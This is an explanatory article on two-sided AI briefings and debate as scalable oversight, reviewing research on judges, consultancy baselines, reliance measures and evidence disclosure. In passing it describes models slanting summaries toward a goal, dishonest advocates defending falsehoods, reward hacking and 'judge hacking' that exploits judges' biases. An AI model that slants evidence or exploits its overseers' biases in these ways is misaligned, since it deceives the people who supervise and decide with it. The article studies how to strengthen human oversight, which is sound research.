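# Two AI models arguing opposite sides before a human decision-maker

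## What is a two-sided AI briefing, and what is it meant to repair?

In a two-sided AI briefing, AI models write arguments for and against one result or action for a person who then decides. The idea comes from scalable oversight, the branch of AI safety research that looks for ways to let people supervise systems whose work they cannot fully check. The most similar method in that field is debate, in which two models defend different answers in front of a judge. Researchers at OpenAI proposed debate in 2018 as a way to train models. A briefing instead uses much the same format to help a person accept or reject one result or action.

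Suppose an AI system reports to a research director at a battery company that a cheap additive makes cells last about a fifth longer. The system has gone through six years of the company's test records, written its own analysis code and run simulations. The director must either commit a pilot production line to the finding and close a rival project, or reject it and risk losing the company's best lead. She is a chemist, not a statistician, the analysis runs to tens of thousands of lines, and repeating it would take her staff most of a year. Most of the cells with the additive also came from a newer production line, which might itself explain why they lasted longer, and nobody at the company knows whether it does.

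### One explainer

Suppose first that a single AI model explains the finding to her. She can ask questions, but everything she learns about the evidence comes through that model, so she depends on which facts it picks, how it frames them and how sure it sounds.

A two-page explanation of six years of records leaves out nearly all of them. If it doesn't mention the production line, she cannot tell whether the model rated it unimportant or missed it. The explanation may also not describe how the system reached its result. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) stress in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that an explanation can be plausible without being faithful, and that a model's written reasoning can omit factors that biased its answer.

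*JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) measured how much models change their presentation of facts when they have something to promote. In each of 160 invented scenarios, twelve model configurations received the same six facts, three favourable and three adverse. Each model wrote one summary under neutral instructions and another in the role of an institution with a goal, such as increasing adoption of a product. The choice of facts hardly changed, and even in the worst model the balance shifted by the equivalent of one fact in about ten summaries. The order and wording changed more. Favourable facts tended to come earlier, and the wording favoured the goal, as when a maximum of $8,900 becomes "just $8,900". The result is only partly reassuring about omission, because six short facts fit into any summary, while a model summarising six years of test records would have to leave most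 of them out. The benchmark also scores only the summaries, so it doesn't show how much the slant would affect a reader's decision.

Models can change a text's framing without any such goal. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) reports that they did so in about 22% of summaries, measured by the shift in sentiment between source and summary.

The explainer's confidence also affects how confident people feel. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of people checking factual claims with an AI system's help, participants felt surer of their own decisions when the system's certainty was high. The difference was only a few tenths of a point on a seven-point scale, but it was larger than the effect of whether the system's advice was correct.

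A director who works with the same system for years might hope to learn when to trust it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people hold five conversations in a row about questions in science, logic and probability, with an adviser that was always right, always wrong or right half the time. People who saw the correct answer after each conversation came to trust the reliable adviser 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the always-wrong adviser persuaded them 48% of the time and the reliable one 38%, and Jones and colleagues count the two as equally persuasive. The director would have more than five conversations to learn from, but her feedback is worse than what those who saw the answers received, because cells take years to age and a finding she rejects may never be tested.

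The system is usually right, which adds to the problem. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, point to automation bias, the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct and to pay too little attention to contrary evidence. A director who has seen the system succeed has good reason to expect success again, and that expectation affects how she reads the next explanation. Recchia and colleagues also describe a potential "dependency trap" in which people want AI help most where their own judgment is weak, but need that same judgment to know whether the help is sound.

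### Two advocates

In a two-sided briefing, she has two models. One has instructions to make the strongest case for accepting the finding, and the other to make the strongest case for rejecting it. Each reads the other's case and replies, and then she decides. Because the second model's job is to look for what the first left out, it should bring up the production line early and plainly. The first may reply that the additive also helps among cells from the new line alone. She then has two framings to compare and two confident recommendations that conflict.

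Ordinary decision aids already include parts of this arrangement. Chappidi, Singh and Krauze (2026), in *Who Does What?*, reviewed 113 papers on human decisions with AI support and sorted what the models did into 17 roles. In nineteen of the papers, a model explained its own prediction. In eight, a model gave a counterargument, usually against a decision that someone had already recorded. A two-sided briefing gives the director both cases before she decides.

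Another possible repair uses only one model. Zhang and colleagues let the person accept a claim only on the basis of checks she carries out herself. For example, suppose a conference schedule has *J* requirements. An organiser who picks one at random and compares it with fixed records will catch a faulty schedule with probability at least 1/*J*, whatever the model says to defend it. This approach is attractive when a claim can be split into such checks, because the model's persuasiveness then doesn't affect the result. Much of the battery finding can't be split up that way, because deciding whether the new production line explains the longer life requires weighing evidence rather than checking a list of requirements.

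### The terms

The experiments on this subject share a small vocabulary.

| Term | Meaning | In the director's case |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | The person (in some studies an AI model) who reads the arguments and decides | The director |
| Advocate | An AI model or person arguing one side; the debate literature says "debater" | The model that argues for rejecting the finding |
| Debate | Two advocates defend different answers and can respond to each other before the judge decides | One model raises the production line, the other answers, and then she decides |
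| Consultancy | One adviser argues for an answer assigned at random, and so is right half the time | A coin toss settles whether her only adviser must defend or attack the finding, and she does not see the coin |
| Open consultancy | One adviser argues for the answer it chose itself | The system that produced the finding explains why she should accept it |
| Information gap | The advocates can read material that the judge cannot | Both models have the full test records, and she sees only what they quote |

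The format varies between studies. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had both advocates write at the same time in each of three rounds and limited the whole transcript to 900 words. In an interactive version, the judge could question either side between rounds. Recchia and colleagues used a looser format, a two-sided briefing that is not strictly a debate. One model wrote an argument for each of two answers, and people read both before questioning the model freely.

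Consultancy needs more care because so many results take the form "debate did better than consultancy". *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a baseline. The consultant's side is assigned at random, which makes consultancy comparable to debate, where the right answer is equally likely to be on either side. It also represents a worst case, in which an expert argues for falsehoods as readily as for truths. But the random assignment is unrealistic, since a system that was wrong half the time on yes-or-no questions would be no more useful to the director than a coin toss. Her situation with a single explainer is closer to open consultancy, in which the adviser picks its own side. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) uses this term, which Recchia and colleagues trace to a 2024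 text by Roger. When debate beats ordinary consultancy, it beats an adviser that the experimenters deliberately made unreliable, and Kenton and colleagues think this is probably a weak baseline.

The information gap usually comes from a story that the advocates can read and the judge cannot. Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues both used science-fiction stories. The advocates could show the judge short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. Under the limits that Michael and colleagues set, a round could reveal at most about 1.8% of an average story. This gap stands in for superior ability, and it only partly resembles the director's situation. She can open any test record, but she lacks the time to read them all and the statistical knowledge to interpret them. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues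 (2026) came closer to her situation because they hid no text from their human judges and relied on the advocates knowing more than lay people about ten scientific and technological developments.

### From training method to decision aid

The format goes back to *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018). When people train models with feedback, they can reward only the good answers they are able to recognise, and the paper proposed a game to remedy this. Two agents see a question and state their answers, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information, and one agent's gain is the other's loss. The proposal rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on holiday. One agent says Alaska and the other says Bali. The first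 objects that the passport will not arrive in time for Bali, the second replies that an expedited one takes two weeks, and they continue until the judge can settle the point still in dispute.

Language models of the time could not sustain such a conversation, so in the paper's one formal experiment, two programs took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to an image classifier, with no language or people involved. OpenAI's announcement, *AI safety via debate* (2018), compared the intended human judge to a jury listening to expert witnesses.

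Irving and colleagues let both agents choose what to argue for, and the two might even give the same answer. But the director's second model has to attack the finding even if the finding is sound. In most later experiments, the researchers also assign the sides.

The larger difference is how the verdict is used. In the 2018 proposal it is a score that, over many debates, trains the agents towards whatever wins. Once training is over, the model can answer without a debate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind give a recent example of this use. They trained one model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise the solutions, with a weaker AI model as the judge. The judge voted eight times on each exchange. If six votes went to the solver, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's 0.25. No person judged the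 exchanges. The solver learned to exploit the judge's errors far less than a solver trained without a critic.

The director gives one verdict, and it is the decision she has to live with. A training run uses thousands of verdicts, so it can tolerate many wrong ones as long as they don't all lean the same way. Even if debate works perfectly as a training method, she still depends on the facts and framing of a single explainer, though with luck a more honest one. So evidence that debate trains better models does not show that it helps people decide. The human experiments are more useful to her because they measured whether a judge who heard both sides ended up right, even though many of the researchers who ran them had training in mind.

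### Two views of what opposition does

Some advocates of debate hope the human will understand why an answer is right, as well as reach it. Samuel Bowman, a co-author of both story-reading experiments, gave a strong version of this hope in a talk, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*. He said that whenever people rely on an answer, the process should end in a context where "the human fully understood why that answer is correct", with little deference to the model. On this view, having two models argue opposite sides returns the decision to the human. The models find the point about the production line and, by arguing, reduce it to something she can assess. She then sees for herself whether it undoes the finding.

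The other view is that opposition only changes what the decision-maker relies on. For example, Irving and colleagues imagine a judge who must rule on a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics she has never seen. The advocates argue until the dispute comes down to one small inference, whose logic she can check without knowing what its terms mean. She may well pick the right side, but she still does not understand the proof, and her verdict is only as reliable as her assumption that the losing advocate attacked the weakest step and was about as skilled as the winner. Carro and colleagues add that capable models may learn to exploit judges' prior beliefs and biases, a failure that researchers call judge hacking.

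Both views allow that the director may be right more often with two advocates than with one explainer, but they disagree about why. Where she used to accept findings because the explainer was usually right, she may now accept them because they survived an attack. That could be the better rule, but she would follow it just as readily when the attacking model had missed a flaw.

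## How can a judge's own judgment be told apart from reliance on the format?

A judge who checks nothing can still be right very often if the correct side usually argues better. Suppose the advocate for the correct answer makes the more convincing case in 84% of debates, a share called the truth advantage. A judge who always sides with the more convincing advocate will then be right 84% of the time. Michael and colleagues measured the same accuracy when people judged debates between human advocates about stories that only the advocates had read. We can't tell from that figure alone how much of the accuracy came from the judges' own judgment.

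A director who does check could get the same score. Suppose the true side argues better in only 70% of briefings, but the director correctly works out the answer herself in 47% of all briefings. In the other 53% she follows the better-argued case, so her accuracy is 0.47 + 0.53 × 0.70, or about 84%. The two directors' accuracy differs only when the false side argues better. The first is then always wrong, while the second is right about half the time.

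Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, explain why debate scores are ambiguous in this way. They grade an oversight method by comparing how strongly a judge believes an AI arguing for the truth and one arguing for a falsehood. With a single adviser, these are two separate conversations. If the judge believes the truthful adviser with probability 0.8 and the lying one with probability 0.6, the score is log(0.8) − log(0.6), or about 0.29. In a debate between two copies of the same model that write at the same time, both arguments are in one transcript, and the judge can believe one side more only by believing the other less. The score therefore measures both the advantage of truth over falsehood and the judge's accuracy, without separating them. That suits people who want to train models, since they need the truth to win for whatever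 reason, but the director needs to know why it won.

Michael and colleagues examined why judges got some debates wrong. In 38% of these debates, the judge had missed a clear argument by the honest advocate, and in 13% the judge had decided on superficial behaviour. The researchers did not label the debates that judges got right, so these figures leave out judges who went by style and happened to be correct. One hint that the judges themselves mattered is that the best two were right in all 36 debates they judged between them. But picking out the best two after seeing the results partly selects for luck.

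### The deference baseline

Whether a debate score is good depends on the baseline it is compared with. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time when it can choose its own answer. In consultancy, a coin toss picks the AI's side, so a person who always follows it scores 50%. In open consultancy, the AI chooses its answer, so the same person scores 80% without checking anything. That 80% is the deference baseline, the accuracy a person would reach by always accepting the answer the AI gives when it is free to choose. If people who hear a debate score 78%, they are 28 points above the consultancy score but two points below the deference baseline.

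In the 2024 post *Open consultancy*, Roger urged researchers to check that debate improves on this simpler arrangement. Julian Michael, the lead author of the story-reading experiment, defended the coin toss in a reply. He argued that if a model is right 90% of the time, a person can defer to it and score 90% without supervising it at all. Starting with so much information makes it hard to see what any method of supervision adds, and a useful effect is easier to detect when the judge starts at 50%. He thought open consultancy could be fairly compared with a debate in which the judge also learns how probable the AI considers each answer.

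His defence works for an experiment that compares methods, but it doesn't help the director much. She knows which side the system took because it reported the finding. She can always just accept that finding, so a briefing leaves her worse off if it makes her less accurate than she would have been by accepting it.

A protocol can be highly accurate even if the judge provides no oversight. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues describe a hypothetical protocol called OpenTrust, in which the AI picks an answer and the judge always believes it. When they let an older Claude model choose which answer to defend on a sample of school mathematics problems, it chose the correct one more than 90% of the time. OpenTrust would therefore outscore methods that rely on a weak judge.

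The same problem arises when most findings deserve acceptance. If four in five are sound, a director who accepts everything scores 80% and catches none of the faulty ones. For this reason, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a study with AI judges only, used macro-F1 instead of plain accuracy. Macro-F1 scores "correct" and "incorrect" verdicts separately, based on how often each verdict is right and how many of the relevant cases it catches, then averages the two scores. The director who accepts everything would get 0.89 for her acceptances and zero for her rejections, an average of about 0.44.

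### Measures of reliance

Overreliance means accepting an AI's answer when it is wrong. In a two-sided briefing, the two models recommend opposite things, so "the AI's answer" must first be defined. The sensible definition is the answer the AI gives when it is free to choose a side. In the director's case, that is the original finding.

Researchers also disagree about which cases to count as reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 papers on people who decide with AI advice. Some count every wrong final answer that matches wrong advice, while others count only those where the person started with the right answer. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses the stricter count, because someone whose first answer already agreed with the advice may not have relied on it. The stricter count requires a record of the first answer, which 20 of the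 22 papers collected.

A judge makes a harmful reversal when they switch from a correct answer to a wrong one after hearing the arguments. Harmful reversals only partly overlap with overreliance.

| Judge's first answer | Answer the AI gives when free to choose | Judge's final answer | How researchers would count it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance and a harmful reversal |
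| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance on the looser count only |
| Right | Right | Wrong | A harmful reversal without overreliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Underreliance, the rejection of correct advice |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct reliance on the AI |

Hearing two sides creates a particular risk of harmful reversal without overreliance. The attacking model may persuade the director to abandon a correct finding that she and the original system had both reached. A single explainer that agreed with her would not have pushed her towards the mistake.

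Average accuracy doesn't show how many judges changed their answers in each direction. Suppose 41 of 100 judges are right before a debate and 58 are right afterwards. That 17-point gain could mean that 17 judges corrected themselves and nobody got worse, or that 30 corrected themselves and 13 gave up a right answer. In the second case, the debate misled almost a third of the judges who started out right.

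Measuring how much people rely on an AI also doesn't show whether they were right to rely on it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two common measures of reliance. Switch fraction is how often people change their first answer to the AI's, and weight of advice is how far they move towards it on a continuous scale. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates how often someone follows the AI from how well they tell its good advice from its bad. For example, two people might each follow an 80%-accurate AI on 80% of yes-or-no questions. If one picks the occasions at random and the other follows it only when it is correct, the first is right 68% of the time and the second is always right.

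A judge is well calibrated if her confidence matches how often she is right, so that when she is 80% sure, she is right 80% of the time. Michael and colleagues sorted judges' final verdicts into ten-point confidence bands and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy. The gap was 11 percentage points in debates between human advocates and 17 when a single human consultant argued. Even in the debates, judges who were at least 95% sure were right only 88% of the time.

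Confidence can be informative without being well calibrated. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, 61% of the people who had read a debate were right. Accuracy was 75% in the roughly 28% of judgments where confidence was at least 85 out of 100, still well below the confidence those people reported. Looking separately at people who stay wrong is also useful. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), judges with mainstream views on COVID-19 who were wrong both before and after gained about twice as much confidence from consultancy as from debate.

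A judge can be well calibrated without using their own judgment. For example, a director who accepts every finding from a system that is 80% accurate, and always says she is 80% sure, is perfectly calibrated.

### Four tests

No single measure separates a judge's own judgment from reliance on the format, but four practical tests each rule out some explanations.

| Test | Pass | Failure |
|---|---|---|
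| Does the judge beat the deference baseline? | Over many briefings, the director is right more often than the system whose findings she reviews | She would have been right more often by accepting every finding |
| Does the verdict stay put when only presentation changes? | Directors who read a longer or differently worded case built on the same evidence reach the same verdicts | Verdicts move towards whichever side the researchers rewrote |
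| Does the judge check any claim against evidence? | She opens the test records and compares cells from the old and new production lines | She repeats an advocate's claim about the records as her reason |
| Does what she learned carry over to a related question? | Without help, she spots a similar problem in another finding | She can repeat the verdict on the first finding but misses the problem in the next |

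Judges often fail to reach the deference baseline. In an experiment by Recchia and colleagues, for instance, people who read arguments for both answers scored 73%, while the AI alone scored 75%. The researchers knew of no public test with human judges, and one of the strongest models of the day as the consultant, in which an oversight method had beaten open consultancy. Judges who fall short of the baseline may have thought for themselves and made mistakes, so their scores don't prove that they relied on the format.

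A person can also outscore an AI without weighing its arguments. Recchia and colleagues describe a strategy of answering the questions one knows and deferring to the AI on the rest. If a person knows 15% of the answers for certain and an AI is right on 80% of the others, she scores 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.80, or 83%, and beats the AI. They suspect that this happened in an influential 2022 experiment, in which people who could chat with a model did better on factual questions than either people or the model alone. They found in the transcripts that conversations ending in a right answer averaged 4.5 human turns, while those ending in a wrong one averaged 5.6. Accuracy was highest where people had not talked to the model at all. This pattern fits the strategy but doesn't prove it, because people may have talked longer about harder questions. The strategy also helps less as models improve, because there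 are fewer questions on which the person knows better.

For the presentation test, researchers have to compare groups, because a person's first reading of a case affects their second. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports that verdicts moved an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side whose presentation the researchers had changed. This average cannot identify which readers the wording swayed. A steady verdict is also weak evidence of independent judgment, because a director who accepts every finding would pass the test. Researchers should therefore also change the evidence and see whether the verdict moves when it ought to. Some sensitivity to presentation is reasonable, since the director's verdict should change if a clearer account of the production line helps her see the problem for the first time.

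The checking test gets closest to what the judge does. Elasky and colleagues applied it to AI judges assessing solutions to programming and logic problems. One model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model gave the verdict. The researchers reviewed the judges' correct verdicts for signs that the judge had worked through the problem itself. In three of the five pairings of models, judges checked in 91–100% of these cases when a critic was present, and debate improved their verdicts over open consultancy. In the other two pairings, debate made no measurable difference. With a critic present, one of the judges in those pairings began to summarise the critic's view instead of testing it, and the share of cases in which it checked fell from 67–82% to 16–31%.

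The judges that did check scored within three macro-F1 points of their critics. Those scores were consistent with copying the critic, and only the transcripts showed that the judges hadn't. The study can't show how much the checking itself contributed, because in the two pairings without a gain, the critic was also no better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions.

Researchers can record which sources human judges open. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) had 199 participants answer six factual questions with a chatbot that was wrong half the time, while a browser extension logged the pages they visited. Some participants checked everything and others nothing, and overreliance persisted although everyone was free to look things up. Web searches did not predict higher accuracy, but consulting another AI did. The payment was ten pence a question, and a director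 with a production line at stake would presumably try harder. Still, low effort seems to be common. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026), people clicked on an answer's references about 12% of the time even on the system where they clicked most, and they were mostly satisfied with the answers.

A judge may open a source without testing the claim it is meant to support. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) cites an experiment in which people who verified sources became better at telling when to rely on an AI, but still accepted some of its wrong answers. The guarantees in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* depend on how often a check passes a false claim even when the person does it properly, and how often the person does it wrongly. If those rates are 30% and 10%, a false claim could survive up to 40% of the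 time. The advocates also influence what a judge checks, since the director is likely to start with the records they mention.

Carro and colleagues tried the carry-over test with people. They wrote a true and a false general picture of each topic, and the advocates had to argue in line with one or the other. For example, a participant might read a debate about American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s and then answer a question about an accident in 2000. Participants who answered a related question like this were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 57.6% for those who answered the debated question. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit carries over. This evidence is weak, because the result for related questions was not significantly better than chance, and the true difference between the groups could plausibly be as large as 13 to 15 points in either direction.

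A reader could also do well under this design by simply trusting the winning side. Someone who accepted that side's general picture, in this case that supersonic airliners did fly, would get the related question right without knowing why the picture was correct. A reader who believed the wrong side would carry the error over just as easily. A stricter test would give the director a new finding and no models to help her. For example, the treated cells in that study might all have come from a different supplier, and the researchers would see whether she asked about it. If she did, she would have learned something she could use again, though perhaps only after giving her first verdict.

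## Why should opposing arguments help someone who cannot check the answer?

People can often recognise a mistake in an answer they could not have worked out themselves, provided somebody points it out. Irving and colleagues based their case for debate on this ability. Their argument has three premises: each advocate gains by exposing the other's errors, a false case has a weak point that a capable opponent can find, and the judge can recognise that weak point once she sees it. If all three hold, an advocate that defends a falsehood is likely to lose, and the judge can side with the winner without solving the problem herself.

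Economists who study biased experts reach a similar conclusion without relying on refutation. In their models, two opposed parties each show the facts that help them, and the decision-maker sees more than either would have shown alone. If opposing arguments help mainly through disclosure, the director needs two good cases, but if they help mainly through refutation, she needs the two AI models to answer each other.

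### Narrowing the dispute

In a debate, one advocate wins only if the other loses, so each has an incentive to point out any errors it finds in the other's case. In the director's briefing, the second model attacks the finding because she instructed it to, not because it is rewarded for winning.

Irving and colleagues use the counting of prime numbers to show how an opponent can expose a false claim. Suppose one advocate says there are 169 primes up to 1,000, when there are 168. It must also say how many lie in each half of the range. The lower half contains 95, so if the advocate reports that number correctly, it has to claim 74 for the upper half, which really contains 73. The opponent points to the upper half, the advocate gives a count for each half of that range, and the process repeats. After about ten splits, a single number remains, which the advocate must call prime. For a billion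 numbers, it would take about thirty splits. The judge only has to check that each pair of counts adds up and test whether the last number is prime.

The judge never learns how to count primes, and her verdict depends on which halves the opponent chooses to challenge. If the opponent even once picks a half that the other advocate reported correctly, she accepts the false count.

The general result, from the theory of computation, models the judge as a fast procedure *H* that reads a statement and returns yes or no. On her own, she answers a question *q* with *H*(*q*). With one adviser, she says yes if some argument *x* convinces her, written ∃*x* *H*(*q*, *x*). This lets her settle only problems whose answers come with a proof short enough for her to check. With an opponent who may reply *y*, the adviser needs an argument that still convinces her after every possible reply, written ∃*x* ∀*y*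 *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*). Further rounds add more alternating ∃ and ∀ terms. Irving and colleagues prove that with perfect play and enough rounds, she can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

This is only an analogy, since people tire, skip steps and favour conclusions they like, and no real advocate argues perfectly. But it explains why a debate about a huge body of evidence can be short. The full reason for an answer may be an enormous tree of points and counterpoints, but the two sides follow only one path through it. If both sides are strong, the result on that path is evidence about the rest, much as a beginner can tell which of two Go professionals is probably better from the score of one game.

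Finding the weak point can take a lot of computation. In the prime example, the opponent can choose the right half only if it already has correct counts for both. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that the original framework assumed the honest side could simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps, which soon becomes impossible as problems grow. They designed protocols in which the honest side needs only a polynomial number of steps, which grows far more slowly, even when the dishonest side uses exponentially many. Their protocols also cover systems that behave partly at random. These results support the premise that an opponent can find the flaw, but only for tasks that fit the protocols. They don't resolve the case where a false argument is so tangled that neither side can locate its error.

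In the 2018 experiment with handwritten digits, the rules sometimes kept the honest side from showing the flaw in a false claim. The image classifier that acted as judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time from six pixels picked at random. When two opposed programs picked the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. Many of the dishonest program's wins came from passing off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9. The programs could reveal only bright pixels, so the honest one could not point to the dark gap where an 8 would have had a stroke. The dishonest program also had to name its false digit in advance. When it could instead win with any wrong digit the classifier chose, the honest program's share of wins fell to 74.4%. This is a reason for the director to have the defending model commit to a precise version of the finding before the attack begins.

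Judges also have to accept that one exposed flaw is enough to decide a debate, because otherwise it must cover every point and is no longer short. This works for a proof, which fails if any step is wrong. The battery finding, however, rests on several pieces of evidence, none of them conclusive, and refuting one doesn't refute the others. Irving and colleagues suggest that advocates state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak one only if the advocate has overstated it. They thought experiments would be needed to show whether people can judge debates of this kind.

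Their main worry about people was belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether its conclusion fits what one already thinks. Two findings described earlier also bear on the premise that judges recognise a flaw once they see it. The judges in Michael and colleagues' study sometimes missed a clear argument from the honest side, and Liu and colleagues shifted verdicts by changing only the presentation.

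### Six facts and two advocates

Suppose that six facts in the test records bear on whether to accept the battery finding, and that the director can check any of them once someone shows her where to look. Four favour acceptance (A) and two favour rejection (B), and for simplicity they all carry the same weight. If only B's advocate briefs her, she sees the two facts against the finding and rejects it. If A's advocate briefs her as well, she sees all six and accepts the finding by four to two. She gets all the facts even though each advocate presents only those that favour its own side and doesn't have to read the other's case.

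Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, analysed situations like this one. They assumed that the parties can withhold information but cannot invent it, because the decision-maker can verify whatever they show. As the economists Gentzkow and Kamenica summarise the central point, all the information is revealed if, whatever the truth is, some party wants it known.

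Milgrom and Roberts also found that competition may be unnecessary. Suppose the director knows that there are six relevant facts, and that B's advocate has all of them and would show her any that helped its case. If it shows her only two, she can infer that the other four favour A. She can then get the right answer from a single biased adviser, but only if she knows what evidence could exist and what the adviser wants.

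The director knows what each model wants, because she wrote the instructions. She doesn't know how many relevant facts six years of records contain, so she can't infer much when a model leaves something out. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition alone is not generally enough for a decision-maker in her position, but that sufficiently opposed interests can reduce or even remove the need for this background knowledge. This is perhaps the best theoretical argument for a two-sided briefing, because it requires so little of the decision-maker.

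The argument relies on several assumptions about the evidence. If an advocate can make up a test result, the director can't rely on the count of four to two until she has checked every claim. If each advocate has room for only two facts, she sees two on each side and learns nothing about the balance. The facts may also differ in weight. For example, the new production line is one of the two facts against the finding, but it could outweigh all four in its favour. And she won't learn about a fact that neither side discloses, however strongly the two are opposed.

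*Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) models parties who each want to push the decision-maker's belief in one direction. Each party may or may not hold a piece of evidence, different parties hold different pieces, and disclosing a piece has a cost *c* for the party that holds it. Adding a second party doesn't change what the first discloses when *c* is zero, but it can make the first disclose less when *c* is positive.

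For example, suppose A's advocate holds a test result that would make the director 70% sure the finding is sound. If the advocate withholds it, she will be 60% sure. Disclosure gains the advocate ten points, which outweighs a drawback equivalent to eight. Now add B's advocate. Having seen the test result, A's advocate also estimates a 70% chance that the finding is sound. It therefore predicts that any further evidence will, on average, move the director from 60% towards 70%, even though an opponent is choosing that evidence. Say it predicts she will end up at 64%. Disclosure now gains only six points, which is less than the drawback, so A's advocate withholds the result.

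Kartik and colleagues show that the loss can outweigh what the second party contributes, leaving the decision-maker worse off with two opposed advisers than with one biased adviser. The effect reverses when hiding evidence is penalized instead, for instance by a fine if an auditor finds out. Each party then discloses more when it expects the other to do so, and a second party always helps. Disclosure itself is little burden for an AI model writing a briefing, since adding a fact takes almost no effort. A tight word limit might act a little like such a burden, because each fact takes room from another.

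These models mostly assume that the parties already hold their evidence. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, ask who will look for it. They assume that the person in charge cannot observe how hard an investigator searches and can base rewards only on the final decision. This makes it hard to motivate one investigator to look for evidence on both sides, because if the investigator finds some on each side, the two cancel out and the decision is the same as if nothing had been found.

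A numerical example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a search on either side succeeds 40% of the time, and the director departs from her default plan only when she has evidence on one side alone. If she pays a single investigator a bonus whenever she departs from the plan, it earns the bonus 40% of the time by searching one side. Searching both sides earns the bonus when exactly one search succeeds, which happens 2 × 0.4 × 0.6, or 48%, of the time, so the second search adds only eight percentage points. Now suppose she uses two advocates and pays each a bonus when the decision goes its way. If the opponent is also searching, an advocate wins only when its own search succeeds and the opponent's fails, so searching raises its chance of a bonus from zero to 0.4 × 0.6, or 24%. Opposed advocates therefore have a much stronger reason to do the second search.

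Later work changes some of these assumptions. *Partisan Advocates* allows rewards to depend on the information itself as well as on the decision, and still finds that biased agents cost less to hire than impartial ones. Kartik, Lee and Suen reached a less favourable result in an earlier paper, *Investment in concealable information by biased experts*. When experts must invest to obtain evidence that they can conceal, each searches less if it expects the others to search more. The decision-maker may therefore prefer to consult one biased expert even when an opposed one is available.

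The director doesn't pay her models by result, so arguments about bonuses apply more directly to how developers train models than to how she uses them. But she has a similar problem judging how much effort a model has made. If she asks one model to look for evidence on both sides and it reports that the evidence is mixed, she can't tell whether it searched thoroughly. If she assigns each side to a different model, she at least has two separate searches to inspect.

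### A second case or a rebuttal?

In the example of the six facts, the director would have done just as well if the two models had never seen each other's cases. Debate as Irving and colleagues describe it requires the models to reply to each other. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reports an experiment that separates the effect of hearing both cases from the effect of the replies. An AI judge answered 433 questions about short stories that only the advocates could read, choosing each time between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one.

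They compared debate with three kinds of consultancy. Single consultancy, the ordinary kind, has one adviser. Ensembled consultancy runs this twice, once for each answer, and averages the judge's two confidence scores. In double consultancy, the judge reads both cases together, but neither adviser sees the other's. Each adviser gives two speeches in every format, but debate is the only one in which each side reads the other's first speech before writing its second.

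| Format | What the AI judge has to go on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | One case, for the right answer half the time | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | Both cases, in separate readings, with the scores averaged | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Both cases side by side, with no replies | 75% |
| Debate | Both cases side by side, with replies | 77% |

Averaging a judge's probabilities after hearing each side helps because it cancels the judge's tendency to believe whoever is speaking. Suppose a judge gives the right answer a probability of 90% after hearing the case for it, but gives the wrong answer 70% after hearing the case for that one, leaving 30% for the right answer. In single consultancy, this judge is wrong whenever chance assigns the adviser to the wrong side. Averaging the two judgments gives the right answer (90% + 30%) / 2, or 60%, so the judge chooses correctly.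 Putting the cases side by side also lets the judge compare a claim supported by a quotation with one that isn't.

Seven points of the nine-point gap between single consultancy and debate therefore appear without any rebuttal. The other two may not come from rebuttal either. The consultants had trained to persuade the judge without an opponent, while the debaters had trained against one, so their opening cases may have differed. Judges were also just as accurate after one-turn debates, which leave no chance to reply, as after two-turn debates. Arnesen and colleagues conclude that the judge either did not benefit from the rebuttals or had no good ones to read.

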